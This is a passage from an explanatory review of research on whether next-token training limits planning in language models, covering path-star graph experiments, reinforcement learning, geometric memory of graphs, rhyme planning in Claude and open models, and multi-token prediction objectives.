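| Next-token training only | 50 | 20 | 33 |
| REINFORCE | 50 or lower | 20 or lower | 33 or lower |
| DPO | 50 or lower | 0 | 0 |
| RPO | 50 or lower | 20 or lower | 33 or lower |
| Controlled decoding | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 |
| Q♯ | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 |

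DPO did worst because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Training widened that gap while making both answers less probable. RPO prevented the collapse, but its models still guessed.

### Why the classifier succeeds

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first three methods fail because a transformer has difficulty unlearning the shortcut. This may be part of the reason, but models trained only on the first node also failed, and they had no shortcut to unlearn. The lack of information in the reward explains both failures.

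The experiment also trained these methods for a fairly short time. Each made ten passes through the data, or two million graph presentations, compared with up to 100 million in the original experiments. The learning rate for REINFORCE was a tenth of that for DPO and RPO. Longer training might have changed the results, although there is little reason to expect this, given the earlier failures on the first node.

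The classifier has an easier problem to learn. Given the whole arm 4, 8, 2, 7, it only has to check that the last node is the goal. Given 4, 8, 2, it has to follow one edge before checking, and given 4, 8, it has to follow two. In the general version of the algorithm, the classifier trains on unfinished answers of many lengths. If it did so here, it had the series of easy and harder subtasks that Frydenlund considers decisive. The edge lookup behind the cheat could also help the classifier follow an arm forward to its end. Zhou and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and their experiment does not test it.

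The classifier must still do the hardest part by the time GPT-2 chooses the first node, since a wrong choice there can't be corrected later. With five arms, GPT-2 gives each neighbour of the start a probability of about 1/5. If the classifier is certain which one is right, the adjusted probability of that node is

exp(1/η) / (exp(1/η) + 4)

With η = 0.1, the default in the paper's mathematics experiments, this is 0.9998. The classifier makes the whole decision, and GPT-2 would go back to guessing without it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's doubt therefore still applies to what GPT-2 has learned, but a developer who only needs correct answers could use GPT-2 with the classifier.

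The results also don't favour Q♯ over controlled decoding. The two formulas differ only when the final reward is uncertain after a given token, and on a path-star graph the choice of first node determines the outcome. Zhou and colleagues construct a different case in which one branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the other gives 1 if the model continues correctly, which it does 5% of the time. Controlled decoding selects the first branch because its average reward is higher (0.1 against 0.05). With a small enough η, Q♯ selects the second and learns to get the full reward.

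### A few worked solutions in the training data

Reinforcement learning can be much more effective when the model has already seen some solutions written out in steps. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied this using the parity problem in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). Their result does not cover the path-star task, but Hu and colleagues' construction links the two problems.

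In their version, each bit is 1 or −1, and the parity is the product of the bits. For the input 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, a short response gives only the answer, −1. A long response gives the running product after each bit: 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so the long response is much easier to learn than the short one.

The researchers trained transformers from scratch on 50-bit problems, with long responses in a quarter of the examples. After about ten million examples of next-token training, the models' accuracy was still at chance when they always chose the most probable token. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% with relatively few more examples, and the models' responses grew from one token to 50.

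The models had in fact learned the long method during the first stage, but they used it only as often as it appeared in the data. When the researchers sampled responses at random, a quarter were long and nearly always correct, and the rest were short guesses that were correct half the time. This gives an overall accuracy of

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%

Always choosing the most probable token hid this ability. A long response begins with the first bit, and a short guess happens to match that bit half the time. If a fraction q of responses are long, then after writing the first bit the model is more likely to continue than to stop only if

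q > (1 − q)/2

which means q > 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in their experiments with transformers and proved it for a simpler model made of linear predictors.

Rewards raise this fraction because long responses are correct more often. Suppose each round of training keeps only the correct responses and teaches the model to imitate them. If q starts at 0.25, long responses make up 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 40% of the correct ones, which is above the threshold after one round. Each round doubles the ratio of long to short responses, so even a model that starts with 1% long responses would pass the threshold after six rounds.

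Starting reinforcement learning too early in next-token training sometimes made the responses longer without making them correct. One of the three algorithms was unstable when only the final answer was rewarded and the sampled responses were very varied. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded by itself. The proof for the linear model requires that long solutions not become exponentially rare as the number of bits grows.

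The comparison helps explain why REINFORCE failed on the star graphs. In the parity experiment, the model has two ways of answering, one much better than the other, and the rewards favour the better one. A model that cheats on path-star graphs only guesses, and its correct guesses come from the same procedure as its wrong ones. It earns plenty of rewards at a success rate of 1/d, but it has no better method for them to reinforce. A closer test would first train the model on a few path-star answers that write the arm backward from the goal before answering, and then apply REINFORCE.

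Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on written reasoning as an immediate workaround for the failure, but they doubt that it could work for less structured tasks such as writing stories. Tsilivis and colleagues' results make the suggestion more practical, because their method can work even when worked solutions are rare in the data. But the method needs a reward that reliably identifies correct answers, which is much harder to define for a good plot twist than for parity.

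### Reasoning models on larger graphs

Reasoning models combine both approaches, since developers use reinforcement learning to train them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On a path-star graph, such a model can first write the route back from the goal. Xu and colleagues' models did this after being trained directly on the written search.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how hard a problem general-purpose models could solve without training on the task. An existing benchmark was too easy to measure this, because even its hardest graphs had an average lookahead of less than two steps. On those graphs, OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 96%.

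They therefore adapted Saparov and colleagues' method to generate graphs with a lookahead of 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start, with ten graphs for each combination. These graphs are more varied than path-star graphs. The model had to write a complete path to the goal, so guessing the first step correctly was not enough.

Accuracy fell abruptly as the lookahead increased. For the reasoning models, this happened at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was developed from, failed sooner than the reasoning models. The researchers could afford to run the larger o3 on only some of the graphs. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none with more.

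R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits and tended to write less as the lookahead grew, so running out of space probably doesn't explain their failures.

A further test used graphs consisting of a single chain, so there was no branch to choose. The models did better than with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly on long chains. When the edges appeared in the order of the route, all the models were nearly perfect. As in Frydenlund's experiments, much of the difficulty came from reconstructing a route from shuffled edges.

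### Errors in the written search

Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. They looked at 20 cases where R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path. It overlooked a necessary edge partway along the route in 15 of them and one of the edges leaving the start in five. It also invented an edge in two of the 20. R1 invented edges more often when it gave a wrong path, in 16 of 20 cases. After losing the correct branch, it often continued consistently along a wrong one.

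These errors compound. A model that gets 1% of its lookups wrong and never corrects a mistake would complete 300 lookups without an error only 5% of the time. More branches make this worse, because the model may have to follow several long routes before it finds the right one.

Written reasoning was less reliable when the researchers turned the same graphs into logic problems. Each edge became a statement such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and the model had to give only the next step of a proof. The reasoning models' accuracy fell sharply at a lookahead of about 16 to 32, then stayed near chance, which is 1/2 with two branches and 1/4 with four.

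This format makes models harder to compare because a guess can earn credit. GPT-4o appeared to do best on the harder problems, but it wrote fewer than ten tokens on average, and the researchers suspect it was guessing more often. The test that required a complete path is better evidence of how well the models could search.

The researchers also measured lookahead in several large real-world graphs, including one built from the knowledge base Wikidata. About 99% of the searches there had a lookahead of 100 or less, which was within the range that the reasoning models could handle in the first test.

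The exact limits are probably out of date, because the newest model in the study, o3, came out in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded at chaining lookups without writing them down. A model that makes fewer mistakes per lookup, or can do several at once, should be able to search further before its errors add up, though GPT-6 Astra's result does not measure written search over hundreds of steps.

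## The same graph stored in the model's weights

In the path-star experiments described so far, the model reads a new graph in every prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues kept the star shape and next-token training but had the model memorise one fixed graph. On graphs with thousands of arms, models then found the right arm for goals that had never appeared in their path-finding examples.

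### Learning the edges and some of the arms

Training mixes two kinds of example. An edge example has one node as the prompt and an adjacent node as the target. If the fixed graph were the one in the worked example, the model would learn to answer 8 with 2 and 2 with 8. A path example has a goal as the prompt and the whole arm as the target, so the model would learn to answer 7 with 4, 8, 2, 7.

The model trains on every edge in the graph but on only 75% of the arms as full paths. In the test, it has to write the remaining arms, whose edges appeared in training only individually.

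The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model of similar size from scratch. In a second experiment, they kept the edge examples but cut each path example down to the first node after the start. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report these accuracies on the held-out arms, in percent:

| Graph | Nodes | Chance | Transformer, whole arm | Transformer, first node alone | Mamba, whole arm | Mamba, first node alone |
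|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 5,000, l = 5 | 20,001 | 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| d = 10,000, l = 6 | 50,001 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| d = 10,000, l = 10 | 90,001 | 0.01 | 40 | 57 | 80 | 64 |

Even the lowest score, 40%, is about 4,000 times chance. On that graph, it takes eight lookups to trace an arm back from the goal to the first node. When each prompt instead contains a new graph, the same kind of transformer does no better than chance at choosing between two arms of five nodes.

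The transformer needed both directions of each edge on these large graphs. With only forward edges (8 then 2) or only backward edges (2 then 8), it wrote none of the held-out arms correctly. Language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other, which is known as the reversal curse. Backward edges give the model each step back from the goal, but this is no advantage over the prompt version, where it can read every edge in either direction.

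The path prompts also included pause tokens, fillers that give the network extra positions for computation before it answers. The network learned faster with more of them.

### Trees instead of arms

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tried graphs in which every node between the start and the leaves has two children, so the model has to choose correctly at each node on the way to the goal.

The results depended on which paths were held out of training. When individual goals were held out, the transformer wrote between 88% and 100% of the paths correctly on five such graphs. Many of these paths share most of their nodes with a training path, so the model could reuse much of what it had learned. When everything beyond certain neighbours of the start was held out, accuracy ranged from 4% to 91%, still far above chance, which was at most 0.005%. The method is therefore less reliable when the model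 has to choose repeatedly in a part of the graph that no training path covered.

### Where the 2024 argument breaks down

Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered whether the cheat might do less damage when the graph is stored in the weights. Recalling an edge from memory could be harder than finding it in the prompt, so the model might learn the cheat more slowly. It would then have time to learn the backward search from its errors on later nodes.

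If that were the explanation, the model should start by learning the node before the goal and learn the first node last, as GPT-2 Large did under teacherless training. But the model did not learn the nodes in that order. This is indirect evidence, since a model might learn from later nodes in some other way.

Training on the first node alone is a more direct test because it removes the later nodes as targets. The models still reached 100% on two of the three graphs, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that the first node is too hard to learn by itself does not hold here. The cheat may still use up the supervision from the later nodes, but the models don't need that supervision on these graphs. On the largest graph, the later nodes may still help Mamba, which must have chosen the right first node at least 80% of the time after training on whole arms, compared with 64% after training on the first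 node alone.

### A lookup table or a map

This success is surprising if the model stores its edges as a lookup table. In a language model, each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the network. In what researchers call associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary and say nothing about which nodes belong together. A separate matrix, W, stores the edges, and the score for v as a neighbour of u is

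Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) and Φ(v) are the embeddings of the two nodes. The score is high only if an edge joins them. In the worked example, 7 has a high score with 2, but its scores with 8, 9 and 5 are all equally low. To choose among these three neighbours of the start, the model would have to chain two lookups, which should be as hard to learn as in the prompt version.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose that the model uses a geometric memory instead. The embeddings themselves contain the graph's structure, and in the simplest form the score for nodes u and v is the dot product of their embeddings, Φ(u) · Φ(v). In a plain-language summary, they compare this to an atlas that places every country near its neighbours, rather than a table of adjacent countries.

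For the worked example, suppose training gives each arm its own direction in space:

| Arm | First node | Middle node | Last node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 8 → 2 → 7 | 8: (1, 0, 0) | 2: (2, 0, 0) | 7: (3, 0, 0) |
| 4 → 9 → 1 → 3 | 9: (0, 1, 0) | 1: (0, 2, 0) | 3: (0, 3, 0) |
| 4 → 5 → 10 → 6 | 5: (0, 0, 1) | 10: (0, 0, 2) | 6: (0, 0, 3) |

The dot product of the vectors for 7 and 8 is 3, while the dot products of 7 with 9 and 5 are zero. The model can therefore choose 8 by comparing the goal with the neighbours of the start, without passing through 2. On an arm of ten nodes, one comparison would replace eight lookups. A transformer already compares vectors this way when it scores possible next tokens, so the rule should be easy to learn.

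### Evidence for the map

To look for this structure, the researchers measured the angles between embeddings in the trained models. On held-out arms, the goal was generally closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms. Models trained only on edges showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in the transformer than in Mamba. But when the researchers averaged over all the nodes on each arm, the transformer trained only on edges showed no clustering. Path examples therefore seem to strengthen the geometry considerably, even on arms they do not cover.

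The transformer could still use what it learned from edge training alone. In another experiment, the researchers taught it all the edges first and then the paths. Its accuracy on held-out whole arms peaked at 100%, 100% and 42% on the three graphs. These peaks were brief, and accuracy usually collapsed with further training. The researchers attribute this to the known tendency of fine-tuning to disturb stored facts.

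Close embeddings do not prove that the model uses them to choose an arm. A further test gives stronger evidence, though the researchers call it preliminary. They fixed the transformer's embeddings at their random starting values, so the model could not learn to arrange the nodes in them, and it failed to learn the path task even after 50,000 passes through the data. Fixing the embeddings also removes a large share of the trainable weights, which might contribute to the failure.

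Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, provide stronger causal evidence on a related task, in which a model memorises facts such as a person's birthplace and occupation. In their trained models, a person's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for that person's attributes, and a small network picked out the requested attribute. When they froze this network and gave it suitable embeddings for new facts, it still picked out the right answers, so the facts must have been in the embeddings.

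### Why the map forms

Noroozizadeh and colleagues say they cannot explain why training produces a map when a lookup table would fit the edges equally well. They tested several obvious explanations on small graphs, including a 15-node cycle and a star with four short arms.

The geometry appeared even when models trained on edges alone, so it does not require path-finding practice. The same small networks also had enough capacity for a lookup table, since they memorised every edge when their embeddings were fixed at random values and only one layer was trainable.

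The lookup table is also easier to learn. A wide network with fixed embeddings learned it in two training steps, at a learning rate too high for the geometry to form. At lower rates, the geometry took a hundred steps or more.

The map also has little advantage in compactness on a path-star graph. A lookup table grows with the number of edges and a map with the number of nodes, and these numbers differ by only one. The researchers estimate that the lookup table is at most about twice as complex, but they acknowledge that a subtler measure of complexity might still favour the map.

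They made more progress in explaining where the map's information about distant nodes comes from, using a minimal version of Node2Vec, a method for representing a graph's nodes as vectors. This model has only embeddings and no matrix W, so it can't store an ordinary lookup table. After it was trained on edges alone, its embeddings were combinations of a few leading eigenvectors of the graph. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every node. Except in one leading eigenvector that is nearly constant, these numbers change slowly from neighbour to neighbour, so the leading eigenvectors capture the graph's overall shape.

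The connection to longer paths comes from the adjacency matrix, A, which has a 1 for each pair of adjacent nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Its power Aᵏ counts the routes of k steps between any two nodes. An eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ is also an eigenvector of Aᵏ, with eigenvalue λᵏ. If two eigenvectors have eigenvalues of 2 and 1, the first is twice as strong as the second in A but 256 times as strong in A⁸. A model trained only on single edges therefore also gets approximate information about nodes many steps apart by keeping mainly the strongest eigenvectors.

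Earlier theories usually explained this preference for leading eigenvectors by too few embedding dimensions, a penalty on large weights or training on longer paths. The minimal model showed the preference without any of these. Training multiplies the part of the embeddings along each eigenvector by a factor of

1 + ηc

at every step, where η is the learning rate and c depends on the eigenvector and changes during training. At first, c is negative for almost all of them and most negative for those that change abruptly between neighbours, so these fade fastest. As the embeddings become less distinct from one another, c rises to zero for the leading eigenvectors, which then stop fading.

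This account is only partly proved. It assumes that the eigenvectors stay the same throughout training, which the researchers observed on small graphs but could not derive. It also can't explain why a transformer learns a map rather than a lookup table, because the minimal model can only learn a map. The transformer's embeddings were less orderly than the minimal model's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the transformer uses a mix of the two kinds of memory.

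### When the map does not form

The geometry also depends on the training settings. On the small cycle, a simple network stored the edges purely as a lookup table when its initial embeddings were much larger and its learning rate was low. A higher learning rate or a stronger penalty on large weights restored the geometry.

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found more cases in which transformers memorise a graph without forming a map of it. They trained small transformers to name a neighbour of each node in 60-node graphs, then checked whether nodes that were close in the graph were also close inside the model. On chains and cycles, the rank correlation between the two distances was only 0.04, although the models had memorised the graphs almost perfectly. The correlation reached 0.63 on less regular graphs with some random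 long-range links. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a map forms only when the graph and the task together make the nodes hard to interchange.

Their results are a good reason not to assume that geometric memory is automatic, but they do not directly contradict the path-star results. Their star graph has arms only one node long, so there is no path to trace, and they did not test path-finding. Their main measurements come from the network's last layer, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the geometry in the token embeddings. Simple distance measurements can also miss some geometric storage. In some of Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks, adjacent nodes were far apart and nodes two steps apart were close together, although the embeddings still contained the graph's structure.

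Even where a map forms, some chains of facts may still be hard to follow. Ravfogel and colleagues studied questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" Their constructions for answering without written reasoning need either layers whose width grows with the total number of facts or embeddings whose size grows roughly as Rᵏ, where R is the number of relations and k is the number of steps. With ten relations and three steps, Rᵏ is 1,000. They also proved a lower bound showing that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

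A path-star graph largely avoids this problem. Only one route leads back from each goal, so an embedding that identifies the arm is enough to find the first node. This makes the memorised task unusually well suited to geometric memory, which may help explain why accuracy was less consistent on trees.

### What the result changes

Models trained on next-token prediction fail on path-star graphs when they read the graph in the prompt, but can succeed when they have memorised it. Both versions of the task have the same graph shape and training objective, so these alone don't predict whether a model will succeed. The number of steps doesn't either, since the memorised arms were at least as long as arms on which the prompt version fails.

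The original failure remains because a model can't use the same solution when the labels change with every graph. Node 7 may share an arm with node 8 in one prompt and with node 9 in the next, so no fixed embedding can record which arm it is on. The model would have to build a new map from the edge list each time, before writing its first node. Saparov and colleagues' path-merging network did something similar, but only after training on graphs of many depths.

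The memorised version also shows that training can sometimes avoid Bachmann and Nagarajan's exponential search by changing how the model represents the nodes. Applying their 2024 argument to another task therefore requires showing both that the answer takes many steps and that the model has no representation available that avoids the search.

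## Evidence from stories, poems and full-size language models

Nagarajan concedes in the *FAQ* that the complete failure on path-star graphs depends on their arms not branching, whereas language does branch. This leaves his weaker claim that next-token training may waste data and compute.

He points out that developers also use next-token training outside language, such as on proteins. He agrees that reinforcement learning and written reasoning can help, but asks, without offering evidence, whether rewards can teach a skill that a model lacks entirely, especially in creative work, where rewards are sparse. The claim about waste is easier to test, because if it is true, another training objective should get more out of the same data or computation.

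### Open-ended puzzles

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tested this prediction on four puzzles that have many correct answers:

| Task | What the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two children of the same parent node, then the parent |
| Triangle discovery | Three nodes with an edge between each pair |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of edges that form one circle |
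| Line construction | A shuffled list of edges that form one line |

In the discovery tasks, the model has to learn a fixed graph from its training examples and find new siblings or triangles in it. In the construction tasks, it makes up a new edge list each time.

Sibling discovery is loosely based on jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first because it connects the shoes with the spies.

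The researchers sampled many outputs from each trained model and calculated a score that they call algorithmic creativity:

creativity = (number of different outputs that are correct and new) / (number of all outputs)

An output is new if it does not appear in the training data. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 300 break the rule and 500 copy training examples. If 50 of the remaining 200 are repeats, the score is 150/1,000, or 0.15.

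In sibling discovery, teacher-forcing reveals both children before the model predicts the parent. The model can then identify the parent from its links to both children, without learning to use it when choosing them. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the model will instead learn pair by pair which children belong together. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent-child links but about 250,000 sibling pairs (100 × 50²), so learning the pairs takes much more data. This estimate is too pessimistic if the model can recall the parent from the first child and then pick another of its children. Either way, the argument predicts that the model will learn slowly rather than fail, and that the gap will shrink as the training set grows.

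The researchers fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma with either next-token training alone or a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. The mixture raised creativity on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the discovery tasks, even though they had chosen a learning rate that favoured next-token training. The next-token models lost points mainly by reproducing training examples.

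Teacherless training helped smaller transformers much less, or not at all. But a diffusion model with 90 million parameters consistently beat a GPT-2 model with 86 million, scoring up to five times as high. Triangles, circles and lines have no natural starting point, so reversing the output would not make them easier to learn. Trainin and colleagues had left open whether diffusion models plan or merely avoid the need to by starting somewhere easy. These results suggest that diffusion can also help when there is no easy place to start, at least on tasks with many correct answers.

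The variety of the outputs depended on random strings in the input as well as on the training objective. In the main experiments, the researchers began every training example with a random string and prompted the model with a new one for each test output. Without these strings, the Gemma models showed almost no creativity, even when the researchers sampled their outputs at random.

The same study includes a small test on real text, in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and compared the variety of the summaries at equal quality. Teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one dataset, but the gain was not always noticeable on the other and did not appear in smaller models. Summary quality improved more consistently.

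The puzzles match one part of the story-writing conjecture, since the writer has to decide on a later part before writing an earlier one. But the conjecture predicts arbitrary twists and forced explanations, whereas the next-token models mostly copied. The creativity score could not have detected a forced explanation, because it only checks outputs against a fixed rule.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

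Researchers can look for planning in real text by studying rhyming couplets. The last word of the second line has to rhyme and make sense, which is hard if the writer starts the line without a rhyme in mind. In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word without much forethought.

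The researchers broke the network's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. To test whether the model used them, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there and let the model continue. It wrote, "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing the feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

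The researchers also inserted words that did not rhyme. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a language model can choose a word in advance and write towards it. Under teacher-forcing, Claude could have learned to pick each rhyme only at the end, with the rest of the line in view. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude was also trained further after next-token pretraining, so the result does not show at which stage it learned to plan.

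Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Many were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The researchers calculated the average difference in internal activity between first lines with two different rhymes, then added it to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. The models often ended the second line with the other rhyme. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because a model that retrieves the rhyme only when it reaches the last word would also switch rhymes.

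A further test removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every". The models had to supply the last word with no indication that it should rhyme. All of them produced a word with the original rhyme, such as "trick", more often than chance, so the rhyme must have influenced the earlier words. Even the base models did this, which shows that a model can learn some planning before instruction tuning, though instruction-tuned models generally scored higher.

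The planning may cover only a few words. In the examples that Maar and colleagues analysed, two attention heads in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 carried most of the information about the rhyme, and they usually affected word choice only towards the end of the line. The first line of a couplet also determines which sound the model has to plan for, whereas the opening of a story doesn't determine its ending in this way.

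### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning. A model must have an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. They call the second effect backward planning. This is the part of the definition most relevant to the story-writing conjecture, in which a good author lets Bob's secret loyalty determine how the attack on Alex unfolds.

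Their simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter version got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and accuracy rose steadily with size in between. Suppressing the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an", and strengthening them made it more likely.

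The results for couplets were less positive. When the researchers steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhyme about 60% of the time. But the lines they wrote under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original lines had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

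This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding of backward planning in every model they tested, but the difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any preference for the rhyme had to come from the second line's wording. Both results suggest that the rhyme influences the line but seldom organises all of it.

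Where a model stores its plan for a rhyme does not depend on size alone. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activity at the line break. In the largest models of all three families they studied, activity there contained more information about the rhyme than activity at the first word of the next line. They then replaced the line-break activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Up to 63% of the new lines from Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) used the other couplet's rhyme, but the replacement had almost no effect in Qwen-3 (32 billion) or Llama 3.1 (70 billion).

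Those two models instead relied on the last word of the first line throughout. They could attend to it when generating the rhyme, so the information at the line break may have been a by-product of processing that word. The 63% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%.

Ma and Rui ran the same kind of probe on ordinary text as a control. The probe did no better than guessing from word frequency at eight tokens ahead, which is roughly the distance from the line break to the rhyme. A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, but this result is still a reason not to extend the findings on couplets to prose.

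Hanna and Ameisen found some planning in prose. They took features for particular rhyming words from the couplet experiments and strengthened them while the models continued simple children's stories. Larger models more often worked the word into a suitable phrase, such as "in the night". A plot twist requires planning much further ahead, and these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

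Hanna and Ameisen cite Bachmann and Nagarajan for one possible reason why planning emerges only in larger models. If a model fails to predict "an", teacher forcing supplies the word anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to plan until it has exhausted simpler ways of reducing its loss. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs puts more pressure on it to plan, because it has to continue from its own mistakes.

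This explanation fits the results but has not been tested. The rhyme studies compare models of different sizes and families, not models that differ only in their training objective. They show that a model can learn to plan in text through next-token training, but they do not measure how much more planning it would have learned with another objective.

### Future targets in full-size models

Experiments on pretraining make that comparison directly, though they measure general ability rather than planning. Gloeckle and colleagues' *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) tests the separate-heads design on models with seven billion parameters. After training on 200 billion tokens of text, the model that predicted two tokens at a time matched the next-token model on standard question-answering benchmarks, and the model that predicted four did slightly worse. Both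 wrote slightly better summaries than the next-token model. On one news dataset, a score for overlap with human summaries rose from 16.88 with next-token training to 17.32 with two tokens and 17.58 with four.

Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* that the next few tokens are often the wrong target, because the useful information may come much later. They instead train the model to predict a summary of the text that follows. In the simplest version, the summary is an unordered list of the tokens that will appear. On two-arm path-star graphs, this solved the task at both arm lengths they tried, while a model with one extra head for the token after next failed. A model with four extra heads still failed on the longer arms.

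A list of all future tokens is less useful when many of those tokens have nothing to do with the current text. The researchers showed this with a version of sibling discovery in which each text contains several unrelated families. The list sped up learning when there were few families, but the benefit disappeared with more than six.

Their main method therefore learns the summary. A second language model reads each text from right to left, and its hidden state becomes an extra target for the main model. At position t, the added loss is

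‖A(x₁, …, xₜ) − g(xₜ₊₂, …, x_T)‖²

where A is the main model's prediction and g is the hidden state of the reverse model after it has read everything from the end of the text back to position t + 2. The reverse model learns to predict the token at t + 1 from this state, so the state should emphasise whatever in the later text helps to explain that token. This is close to what the story-writing conjecture calls for, since the main model has to anticipate the parts of the future that bear on its next word.

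The researchers trained models with eight billion parameters on one trillion tokens of text and code. Accuracies, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Next-token | One extra head | DeepSeek design | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
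| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

For mathematics and programming, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

One extra head improved programming but made mathematics worse. The learned summary beat next-token training on five of the six benchmarks and was slightly behind on the sixth, GSM8K, but its lead on MATH is within the margin of error. The ranking of the methods changed with model size. With three billion parameters, the DeepSeek design did best on four benchmarks, and the learned summary's only clear gain on mathematics or programming was on GSM8K.

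When the extra head had to predict a random token from a window of the following text, accuracy generally fell as the window grew, so looking further ahead was not useful in itself. With a 32-token window, accuracy on HumanEval+ was 45.9%, compared with 47.8% for next-token training. On a path-star graph, by contrast, every later node can be predicted from the prompt.

These results support the claim about wasted data better than the claim about wasted compute. All the models were trained on the same text, and the learned summary improved results on several benchmarks. But the reverse model is as large as the main one and trains for just as long, which roughly doubles the computation. The comparison does not show how well next-token training would have done with that much computation.

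Mahajan and colleagues also trained models on only 50 billion different tokens, repeated 20 times. All the methods with future targets then beat next-token training on average, including the DeepSeek design, which had done worse when data were plentiful. This is consistent with the idea that next-token training leaves useful supervision in the data unused. But, as on the path-star task, the extra target may help partly because a small, repeated dataset is easier to memorise.

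### Faster generation is a separate benefit

Mahajan and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 among the large models whose developers have used multi-token prediction. Its adoption is only weak evidence that it improves reasoning, because the extra predictions can also make a model faster.

In speculative decoding, a fast predictor drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The model keeps the tokens it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output follows the same probabilities as ordinary generation, so the method speeds up writing without improving its quality. The gain is largest where planning matters least, because the next few words are easy to guess.

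A model can benefit from multi-token prediction without being pretrained on it. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from ordinary next-token models, which it describes as already containing a lot of information about later tokens. Fine-tuning with added mask tokens, which stand in for upcoming words, lets these models predict several tokens at once without worsening their ordinary predictions. Much of the information about later tokens may concern set phrases and grammar, so it does not contradict the finding that long-range planning is rare.

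### How to test the conjecture on stories

None of these studies tests the story-writing conjecture as Bachmann and Nagarajan stated it. A direct test would train models on the same raw stories, changing only the training objective, and have each model generate its own plots. Readers who did not know which model wrote which story could then judge whether the early events fit the later explanations. Hu and colleagues' comparison on short stories came close, but it supplied the ending to both models.

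The stories that current chatbots write can't settle the question either, because developers train chatbots on much more than raw stories and a chatbot can outline a story before writing it. An outline of the story about Alex and Bob could state that Bob is a double agent before the model writes about the attack, so the model wouldn't have to work this out internally.

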